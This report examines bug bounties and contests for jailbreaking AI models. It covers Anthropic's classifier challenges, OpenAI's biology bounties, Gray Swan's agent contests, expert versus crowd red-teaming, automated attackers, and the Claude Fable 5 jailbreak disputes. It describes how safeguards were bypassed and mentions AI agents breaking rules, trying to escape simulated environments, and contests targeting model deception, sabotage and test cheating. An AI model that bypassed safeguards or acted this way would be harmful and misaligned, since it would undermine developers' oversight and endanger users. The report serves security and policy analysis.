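Sony took the opposite approach with George Hotz, who had become famous at 17 for unlocking the first iPhone. The PlayStation 3 originally let owners install another operating system, such as Linux. In January 2010 Hotz announced that he had broken into part of the console, and that April Sony removed the option, citing security. This angered owners who had used it legitimately. After another group of hackers showed how to defeat the console's protections, Hotz published a key in January 2011 that let people run their own software on it, and Sony sued him within days.

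Sony also got the court's permission to seek records identifying visitors to Hotz's website, which made many of them feel targeted too. The key spread widely anyway. In early April, the hacker collective Anonymous attacked Sony's websites in protest. On April 11, Sony and Hotz announced a settlement in which he agreed not to hack Sony's products again. Later that month, intruders stole personal data from about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, and Sony shut the network down for more than three weeks.

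Nobody has shown that the theft was revenge for the lawsuit, and Anonymous denied responsibility. The protest attacks were clearly a response to the lawsuit, though, and it failed to remove the key from the internet. In 2014 Hotz won $150,000 from Google for breaking into a Chromebook, and Google then hired him to look for flaws.

Apple started its own bounty in 2016, at first only for researchers it invited, with a top reward of $200,000. It opened the program to everyone in 2019 and raised the maximum to $1 million, then to $2 million in 2025. Sony opened a PlayStation bounty through HackerOne in 2020, offering at least $50,000 for critical flaws in the PlayStation 4. Within weeks, Sony let a hacker called TheFlow publish a flaw that it had fixed and paid him $10,000 for. Hobbyists used his work to jailbreak consoles whose owners had not installed the update.

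### Why public phone jailbreaks became rare

In the early 2010s, hobbyists regularly published jailbreaks for new iPhones. Such releases later became rare, but Apple's bounty may not be the main reason. Some hackers probably do report to Apple what they would once have published. For years, though, Apple paid much less than exploit brokers, companies that buy flaws and usually sell them to governments. In 2016, Apple offered at most $200,000, while the broker Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for an iPhone jailbreak that worked remotely.

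Brokers' prices may have discouraged hackers from publishing jailbreaks, since a flaw loses most of its value to a broker's customers once everyone knows about it. A recent dispute suggests that unpublished iPhone attacks are still valuable. In June 2026, a security group called Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on older iPhones. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a lawsuit then accused a researcher of stealing valuable trade secrets and a judge ordered the attack taken down. But iPhone flaws have not always been scarce. In 2020, Zerodium temporarily stopped buying several kinds because too many people were offering them.

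The strongest explanation is probably that phones became harder to break. According to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026), usbliter8 was the first public attack since 2019 to exploit a flaw built into the iPhone's chip, which no software update can repair. The attack requires physical access to the phone and doesn't work on models newer than the iPhone 11, because Apple had corrected the flaw in later chips. Similarly, Pedram Amini, who helped start the Zero Day Initiative, says a single flaw was once enough to break a browser, but an attacker now has to combine about a dozen to break Chrome.

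Harder targets and higher prices also reinforce each other. If a jailbreak takes a team several months, hobbyists will produce fewer of them and each will be worth more to a buyer. Apple also reduced demand for jailbreaks by adding many of the features people had used them to get. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but an AI developer could not count on a bounty alone to produce the same decline in jailbreaking.

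Game consoles offer some evidence that giving hobbyists permission can reduce their motive to hack. Microsoft let Xbox One owners switch the console into a developer mode and run their own programs, which many hobbyists wanted to do and Sony had stopped allowing on its own console. The Xbox One went without a public break of this depth for more than a decade after its 2013 launch, though its strong hardware may explain most of that record. TechSpot reports that a hacker recently achieved one, using a much more difficult method than the iPhone attacks required.

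### AI-written reports

Bounty programs are now struggling because AI has made reports much easier to write. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, which had offered between $100 and $31,337 since August 2022. Google explained that there had been a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about its software supply chain and expects to announce a new format in early 2027.

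Google had first tried a milder remedy. In March it complained of a "massive surge" in AI-written reports, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Some included invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real mistakes in code that nobody could reach. Google demanded stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor flaws, but six months later it closed that part of its bounty program.

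Other programs have had similar trouble. The volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless ones. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in software that many companies use, also paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes fabricated reports arriving on an unprecedented scale, and Garland says in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026) that such reports make genuine flaws harder to identify.

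Bounties have always attracted bad reports, as the Pentagon's pilot shows, but now a report can take minutes to generate and still take an engineer hours to check. Suppose a program receives 100 reports a month, ten of them valid, and each report takes an hour to check. Finding each real flaw then takes ten hours of checking. If AI raises the total to 1,000 reports with 20 valid ones, the program finds twice as many flaws, but each takes 50 hours to find.

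AI can find real flaws. Keverenge notes that one of Google's own AI agents found more than 500 flaws of a common type in the company's web applications. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says that genuine discoveries by AI have overwhelmed Google too. A company that can run such an agent itself has less reason to pay outsiders for flaws the agent can find, and more reason to pay them for flaws it misses.

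Google seems to be moving toward paying hackers. It paid bug hunters a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. This year it raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut some Chrome rewards. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* says that Google now wants concrete proof, a working demonstration and ideally a proposed fix. Google also holds live events for hunters. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that one event in June 2025 produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report.

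Stricter requirements protect the staff who check reports, but they are hardest on newcomers. A hobbyist with one good idea and no track record may not get into an event or know how to write a formal demonstration. An AI developer that copies these rules could exclude the hobbyists it hoped to recruit.

### Where software flaws differ from jailbreaks

Companies developed bounties for flaws that they can usually fix exactly, reproduce reliably and recognize as flaws in their own products. Jailbreaks often lack these properties. Google has excluded some of them from its AI bounty, which covers attacks that steal data or tamper with a victim's account. SecurityWeek reports that Google asks people to report harmful or unwanted content through a button in the product.

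When engineers repair a software flaw, they can rerun the old attack to confirm that it fails, and the repair seldom affects anything else. An AI developer can block a particular jailbreak prompt, but someone may reword it, and broader blocking catches more harmless requests, as Anthropic's June classifier did. Some iPhone flaws are also hard to repair, because Apple can fix them only by selling a new chip. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change its safeguards for every user at once, while Sony had to wait for console owners to install an update.

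The lack of an exact fix also makes it harder to decide whom to pay. Google's reviewers treat two reports as duplicates if both lead to the same underlying problem, which they can usually locate in the code. Suppose two people send an AI developer different prompts that both rely on pretending to be a doctor. The developer could count these as one jailbreak and pay only the first person, or count them as two and encourage everyone to send in small variations. Either rule could be reasonable, but bug hunters need to know it in advance, because disputes over rewards are already among their main complaints.

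Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce reliably. Most software attacks work every time on the same version of the software, but a model may refuse a prompt three times and answer it the fourth. Success is harder to judge as well. A contest judge can see whether a laptop has been taken over, but someone has to decide whether a model's answer is both harmful and correct, which in biology may take an expert. Bounty programs for jailbreaks therefore set a required success rate or a fixed list of questions.

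AI developers may find some bad reports easier to handle than software makers do. An engineer may need hours to show that an invented software flaw doesn't exist, but an AI developer can automatically run a reported prompt 20 times and discard the report if the model always refuses. That would remove many worthless reports before a person read them. It would not filter out prompts that produce something alarming but false.

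Finally, a software flaw usually belongs to one company, while a single jailbreak technique may work on models from several developers that share no code. Each developer has to strengthen its own safeguards, so a hobbyist who reports the technique to only one of them may leave the others exposed. Even with software, it has sometimes been unclear who should pay for a flaw when one company's product runs on another's. Google once paid $5,000 for a flaw in Microsoft Windows because a hacker had used it in an attack on Chrome. Moussouris later put $100,000 of Microsoft's money into the Internet Bug Bounty, partly so that Google could stop paying for Microsoft's flaws.

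## What have AI developers' bounties and contests offered, and what did they find?

In late 2026, someone who jailbreaks a leading AI model might earn $50,000 or nothing, depending on who made the model, what the jailbreak unlocks and whether the person applied in advance. Most public bounties exclude jailbreaks, and those that pay for them mostly admit only vetted applicants. Crowds have found serious jailbreaks in public tests, but small expert teams with better access seem to find them much faster.

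### What each developer pays for

The table compares the main routes open to an outsider. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are based on a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risks. Those companies may have changed their rules since then.

| Route | Who may join | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
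| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only universal biology jailbreaks | $50,000, possibly less for partial success |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | The public | No | Up to $7,500 for other flaws |
| OpenAI's security bounty | The public | No | Up to $172,000 for software flaws |
| Anthropic's private safety bounty | Invited applicants | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 in May 2025 |
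| Anthropic's Fable 5 program | Security researchers | Cyber jailbreaks | No amount announced at launch |
| Anthropic's public bounty | The public, except in sanctioned countries | No, but Anthropic takes reports by email | None stated for jailbreaks |
| Google's abuse bounty | The public | No | Only for other flaws |
| Meta's bounty | The public | No | Only for privacy and security flaws |
| xAI | No jailbreak bounty | No | None |
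| Gray Swan's Arena | The public | Depends on the contest | A share of $300,000 in October 2026 |

The highest rewards go to people who find ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical flaws in its software. An exceptional finding can earn $100,000 before bonuses, which depend partly on the quality of the report and the finder's record with the company. Pogorelec mentions no change to rewards for jailbreaks.

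OpenAI left model safety issues out of its security bounty when the program opened in 2023. TechRadar quotes OpenAI's explanation that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." The safety bounty that OpenAI added in March 2026 pays for some of these issues, up to $7,500 according to Quinn. But for anything outside its listed categories, OpenAI still wants a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy, which few jailbreaks have.

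None of the three OpenAI bounties in the table would pay someone for getting GPT-5.6 to write malware, even though that is the kind of flaw that most worries OpenAI's cybersecurity staff. The biology bounty covers only biology, and the other two exclude jailbreaks.

Anthropic also keeps jailbreaks out of its public bounty. In its May 2026 rules, it asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce them, and doesn't mention a reward. Since May 2025, it has also accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people find on social media or public forums (Anthropic, 2025), so someone could report a jailbreak they didn't write. Its newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 gives security researchers a more formal way to report them, but Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what, if anything, it would pay.

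In 2025, Google's abuse bounty accepted several kinds of attack on AI models, including extracting training data and stealing the model itself, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta accepted only privacy and security problems. The Future of Life Institute found no jailbreak bounty at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. On the evidence above, a hobbyist who found a cyber jailbreak that worked on Claude, Gemini and Grok could have reported it to a dedicated program only at Anthropic.

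### How the jailbreak bounties grew

Anthropic began with an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Testers got early access, detailed instructions and feedback. Anthropic said it wanted to start small so it could reply promptly, and planned to open the program more widely later.

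The next round, in May 2025, raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and tested an updated classifier on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lasted only until May 18. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, also invitation-only. Anyone could apply, but Anthropic was looking for experienced red teamers or people who had already shown they could jailbreak language models. A hobbyist might therefore qualify with a good public record, but probably not on talent alone.

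OpenAI's biology bounties were similar. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. They had to find one prompt that would get it to answer ten dangerous questions. A month later, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to do the same to GPT-5 with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several.

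For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions from ten to five. Having fewer questions made the task easier, although GPT-5.5's safeguards may have been harder to beat. If a prompt gets an answer to any one question 80% of the time, and the tester asks each question once, the prompt will get through all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) but through all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

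In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing program and doubled the prize to $50,000, without saying whether anyone had won the old one. OpenAI may have raised the prize because too few skilled people had applied, or because it now considered a universal jailbreak more dangerous. The new prize is well above FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak in the strongest models, though that estimate is a minimum.

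In August 2025, OpenAI held its largest contest and one of its most open, offering $500,000 in prizes for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models it had just released. Each entrant could submit up to five previously unreported flaws through Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. OpenAI was mainly interested in faults in the model's own behavior, such as deception, sabotage and cheating on tests, so the contest was only partly about jailbreaking. Judges considered how serious, widespread, original and reproducible each flaw was.

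OpenAI could be open about jailbreaks of gpt-oss-20b because anyone could already remove the model's safeguards, so secrecy would have done little good. GPT-5.6 runs on OpenAI's own servers, so keeping a jailbreak secret gives the company time to fix the problem.

### The public contests of 2023

Two events in 2023 showed that many people would attack AI models if someone organized it. The better known took place in August at DEF CON, where Rumman Chowdhury and the other organizers gave visitors 50 minutes each at a laptop. Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to state a falsehood, and tried them on models from eight developers without knowing whose they were using.

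The 2,244 participants held about 17,500 conversations, and roughly 15% ended in an accepted success. The event brought in many people who had never tested a model before, which was one of its purposes. But participants had only 50 minutes, and many of the successes were factual errors or biased answers that would not count as jailbreaks under the stricter definitions developers use now.

In HackAPrompt, an online contest in the spring of 2023, about 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 prompts against three models. The contest had ten increasingly difficult levels, and contestants usually had to make the model produce a set phrase despite its instructions. They solved every level but the last. The organizers used the entries to catalog 29 attack techniques and published the data for other researchers.

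HackAPrompt asked contestants to make models produce a set phrase, which is harmless and which a program can check instantly. This made the contest cheap to run but limited what it could reveal about getting dangerous help from models. Both contests also tested models that are now more than three years old, so they are better evidence of people's willingness to take part than of how well a similar crowd would do today.

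### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic's tests are better evidence about serious jailbreaks because participants had to get past safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the bounty it announced in August 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its new classifiers. They had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to release it.

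Anthropic then made the classifiers less strict and put a demo online from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer a different weapons question at each of eight levels. The first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks would receive $10,000, and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak would receive $20,000.

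The challenge attracted 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a jailbreak that HackerOne calls "borderline-universal," and the other two used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000, $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined.

This result was useful to Anthropic because the crowd found a universal jailbreak, in a demo built for testing, in safeguards that the company hoped to use on its next models. The testing cost less than $15 an hour because almost everyone worked for nothing. HackerOne, which earns money from such programs, calls this a high return on investment. The hourly cost excludes the time Anthropic's staff spent building the challenge and reviewing the results, but the price was still very low for 3,700 hours of work.

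The two tests also show how much the outcome depends on how strict the safeguards are. A prototype that refused too much held out for 3,000 hours, while a more usable version was broken in less than a week. Readers therefore need to know both how long a developer's safeguards held out and how often they blocked harmless requests.

### The bounty before Fable 5

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran another outside bounty, in which participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic counted thousands of hours of testing in total by the US government, UK AISI and other organizations, and that none of them found one either.

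Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is only weak evidence that a model is hard to break. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one every *T* hours, the chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/*T*). In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, the crowd found one in about 3,700 hours. With *T* = 3,700, that chance is about 76%, so the bounty would probably have found none even if Fable 5 had been no harder to break than the 2025 demo.

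By the same formula, finding no universal jailbreak would be surprising (less than 5% likely) only if one took fewer than about 330 hours to find. So the bounty is good evidence that the people who took part could not find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a few days, but weak evidence about what a determined group could do in several months. The calculation also unrealistically treats all hours as equal. The people in the 2026 bounty may have been much more skilled than the 2025 crowd, and they were attacking different safeguards.

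The bounty's result also concerned only universal jailbreaks. Three days after release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then investigated, found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and classed the jailbreak as minor. A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives no assurance about minor ones, and this one led to a suspension of more than two weeks.

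*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a bounty program for AI models that Mozilla started. On Fable 5's first day, 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about still worked on it, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks remain a problem, and the count doesn't measure how harmful each jailbreak was. The result is compatible with Anthropic's, since all 11 could have been narrow. It also suggests that collecting jailbreaks from outsiders has a lasting benefit, because a developer can rerun the collection on every new model.

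### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan has probably done more than any developer to turn jailbreaking into an organized contest. In September 2024, the Pittsburgh company opened its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, about the results. Contestants in the first competition broke models from every developer. They often broke open models from Chinese labs in minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break those too within about a day.

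In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI held a much larger contest on AI agents, models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. Nearly 2,000 people competed for about $170,000. They attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying to make the agents leak private data, carry out forbidden transactions or break other rules. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3%.

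That success rate makes the agents look safer than they were, because an attacker can keep trying. Nearly all of them broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, for example, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others, so the organizers turned the best ones into a standard test for new models.

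In the contest, larger and more capable models were also not reliably harder to break. Davies reached a similar conclusion from UK AISI's own jailbreak tests, in which capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Resistance seems to depend mostly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer, and will need testers again for the next one.

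Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It released new scenarios each week until November 2. The contest covered prompt injection by third parties. Google and Meta have been willing to pay outsiders to attack AI models through Gray Swan, but for a kind of attack that is more likely to qualify for their own bounties than a jailbreak is.

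The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, including members of its Discord channel, though many may only watch, as on other jailbreaking forums. The most successful competitor on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at talking models past their safeguards. A developer using an ordinary job advertisement for a security tester would probably not have found this person.

Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. Models are harder to break, and attacking an agent often requires setting up a website or a test environment as well as writing a good prompt. The Discord channel hasn't lost members, but he says it would have without a lot of effort from Gray Swan. His company benefits if customers think such people are scarce, but the longer times UK AISI needs to break some models support his view.

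He also thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could still become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The new Arena offers training certificates that people can show to employers, and it runs beginner challenges between major contests. Gray Swan invites the best performers to do paid testing for its clients. It also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign NDAs. A hobbyist can therefore work up from public contests to the kind of access that professionals get.

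Gray Swan requires a person to direct each AI agent under test, and bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The company runs these tests in simulated environments and watches for agents trying to break out. A developer that lets hobbyists attack its agents would need similar precautions, because an agent can do damage even if the contestant means no harm.

### Crowds and expert teams

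UK AISI's small team has repeatedly found universal jailbreaks faster than any crowd. According to The Decoder, the team took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version was better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, but UK AISI found more. The jailbroken model could work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to keep its full ability. UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

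UK AISI's efficiency advantage over Anthropic's crowd is probably much smaller than the difference in their hours suggests, which is about 600-fold (six hours against 3,700). The two groups attacked different companies' models, and breaking biology safeguards usually takes longer. In tests that Davies describes, UK AISI needed five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

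UK AISI also had much better access than a hobbyist gets. With GPT-5.6, its testers could read OpenAI's exact policies and the monitoring model's reasoning, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. Some of the difference between experts and crowds may therefore come from what developers let them see.

The closest thing to a fair comparison comes from Fable 5, which both groups attacked before its release. The bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, while UK AISI made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. This favors the experts, but progress toward a jailbreak is hard to measure, and Anthropic did not say in its launch announcement how the two groups' access compared.

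Experts also get better with each model. OpenAI had four private organizations attack GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting June 3, with similar access to the workings of its safeguards. It says people who have tested several of its models already know its rules and systems. Most of this experience is lost when a week-long contest ends and its testers disperse. Gray Swan's permanent community and OpenAI's move from one-off biology bounties to a continuing program may help preserve it.

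When testers report a jailbreak may matter as much as how skilled they are. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, notes that UK AISI's finding was arguably worse than Amazon's, because the jailbreaks were universal and let the model exploit flaws as well as identify them. Yet Fable 5 went offline, while GPT-5.6 went on sale. The two cases differ in many ways, but UK AISI was working with OpenAI before the launch, which gave the company a chance to fix each jailbreak first. Outsiders whom a developer has already recruited can give it the same chance.

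These results differ from Facebook's experience in 2011, when a weekend of public bug hunting found several times as many flaws as a year of hired testing. A large website has many small, separate flaws, so 1,000 people can each find a different one, but finding a universal jailbreak is a single difficult problem, and adding 300 beginners may not help much. Crowds should do relatively better at testing systems that can fail in many different ways, such as agents that handle dozens of tools and tasks.

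### People and automated attackers

Developers can also use AI to attack their own models. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one older data-center chip for about 80 years. OpenAI checked whether a jailbreak was useful by trying it on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to reproduce known software flaws.

With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best one the search had found, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With blocking turned on, it solved 10% with the jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards until the model solved none with that attack, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing. The search found a weakness worth fixing, but stopping one attack was little evidence that the safeguards would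 stop those the search had missed.

Three studies have compared people and automated attackers on the same targets, and they reach different conclusions. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers at Scale AI had experienced red teamers attack several defenses that automated attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. The people succeeded more than 70% of the time. However, they could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks had only one message, which may explain part of the gap.

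*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found the opposite in about 214,000 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges from the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only about 5% of the users automated anything. On challenges that needed creativity, successful manual attempts were often about five times faster than automated ones. The users chose their own methods, and those who could write attack software were probably more skilled already, so automation may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

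*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the most informative of the three. It tested 12 published defenses, most of which had reported that almost no attacks got through. Automated attacks that adapted to each defense broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 participants collectively beat every defense they faced. They were more reliable than the automated attacks, which were easier to repeat.

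Automated attackers have improved since then. In August 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack other models by practicing against them. OpenAI says the model is particularly good at prompt injection, uses strategies like those of human attackers, and improves with more computing power. If such systems keep improving, they will probably take over much of the average contestant's work, just as Google's agents have begun to find the common software flaws that bounty hunters used to report.

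### What a crowd can still add

A developer that already has automated attackers and expert teams would get less from another 1,000 ordinary attempts than from one unusual idea. Crowds are a good source of unusual people, such as the Melbourne lawyer. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, novices' attempts were more varied than those of self-described experts. A developer can find such people cheaply through a contest, because it pays for results and doesn't need to guess in advance who will be good.

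Contests also produce a lot of data. The agent contest's 60,000 successful attempts were enough to build a test that researchers could use on later models. Developers can learn what people try even from failed attempts, and they can use harmless requests that a classifier blocked during a contest to help make the classifier less strict. UK AISI and a private testing firm produce fewer examples, though each may be more serious.

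A public contest is also harder for a developer to misrepresent. Hundreds of people knew how Anthropic's 2025 challenge worked, and some, like Pliny, complained openly about its faults. When a company reports that invited testers found nothing, outsiders have to trust its account of who took part and what they were allowed to do. A public contest loses this advantage if participants must sign an NDA.

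None of these tests gave a crowd and an expert team the same model, access and time, so nobody knows how much of UK AISI's advantage comes from talent. A developer could test this fairly easily in its next bounty by showing half of the participants how the classifiers label each attempt, showing the other half only ordinary refusals, and comparing what they find. If the better-informed half did nearly as well as UK AISI, then developers would be partly causing the shortage of capable testers by withholding this information.

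## When should a jailbreak be reported privately, and when published?

In the first days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hobbyist and researchers at Amazon separately said they had got past its safeguards. The hobbyist posted his results on X, and Anthropic dismissed them. The Amazon researchers' findings reached the US government, which imposed controls that took the model offline. Anthropic doesn't consider either finding serious. Software companies and researchers have rough norms about who should hear of a flaw first and when to make it public, but AI developers have not settled on any such norms.

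### Two reports about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Shortly afterward, Pliny the Liberator announced he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, he credited a method that used several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He also published what he said was the model's system prompt.

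Anthropic replied that Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. Separate classifiers guard the most dangerous subjects, and Anthropic said he had not bypassed them. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It is plausible that another model wrote some of the answers, because Fable 5 automatically passes sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. But only Anthropic could check its records, so everyone else had to rely on Pliny's screenshots or the company's statements.

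The Amazon report was a separate matter. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the White House sent Anthropic a letter at about 5:30 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries and people living in the United States, so it shut out many of Anthropic's employees. A company source told Axios that chief executive Dario Amodei and other Anthropic officials had argued to the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple.

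Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique anyway. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic and Axios both trace the shutdown to Amazon, but some accounts have confused the two reports. Hall, writing for 0DIN, calls Pliny's viral post the "proximate cause," which would make the shutdown a striking example of the trouble a hobbyist can cause by publishing. On the better-supported account, the trouble came from a large company's research team, and Pliny's post led only to an argument.

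On July 24, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but this time did not publish the method. That kept it away from criminals, but outsiders couldn't check his claim. A developer also can't fix a jailbreak from an announcement alone. Withholding a method therefore protects people only if the finder tells the developer or if nobody else works it out.

### How Anthropic's severity scale works

When the government acted on June 12, it had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan also includes a shared guide to how companies should respond.

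The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
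| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does a working attack still need? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

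The four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it. The jailbroken model may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no fix coming soon. Or the jailbreak may be worse when combined with others that are still unfixed.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, assessors stop there and record level 0, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell therefore rates level 0 today, but would have been serious in December 2021. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the alternatives to using it have changed.

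By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably rate level 0 or close to it, since weaker models could do everything in the report. If officials had used the scale and accepted Anthropic's tests, they would have had little reason to restrict Fable 5. This is the best argument for having a scale, but it is also a reason to examine this one carefully, because Anthropic drafted it and lost sales from the restriction.

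Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense when deciding how urgently to respond, but it could understate the harm. If people can get five companies' models to help with the same kind of attack, each company could point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak as harmless, even though attackers would be much worse off if all five fixed the problem. Severity ratings would also fall as models improved, even if the help remained just as useful to a criminal.

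### Developers grade their own failures

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organization MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, object that developers have a motive to understate what outsiders find. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They add that companies often grade findings by unpublished criteria, and that a finding one company gives its top grade might hardly interest another.

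Anthropic's descriptions of the Amazon jailbreak show how much room there is for judgment in grading jailbreaks. In its June statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By June 30 it was calling the jailbreak minor, a grade lower in its own classification. The tests on other models may well justify the change, but Anthropic both ran those tests and defined the grades.

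The rule against lowering a provisional level does little to stop an assessor who wants a low rating, because they could give low scores on the axes. A zero for capability gain would end the assessment immediately. Someone independent would have to check the axis scores.

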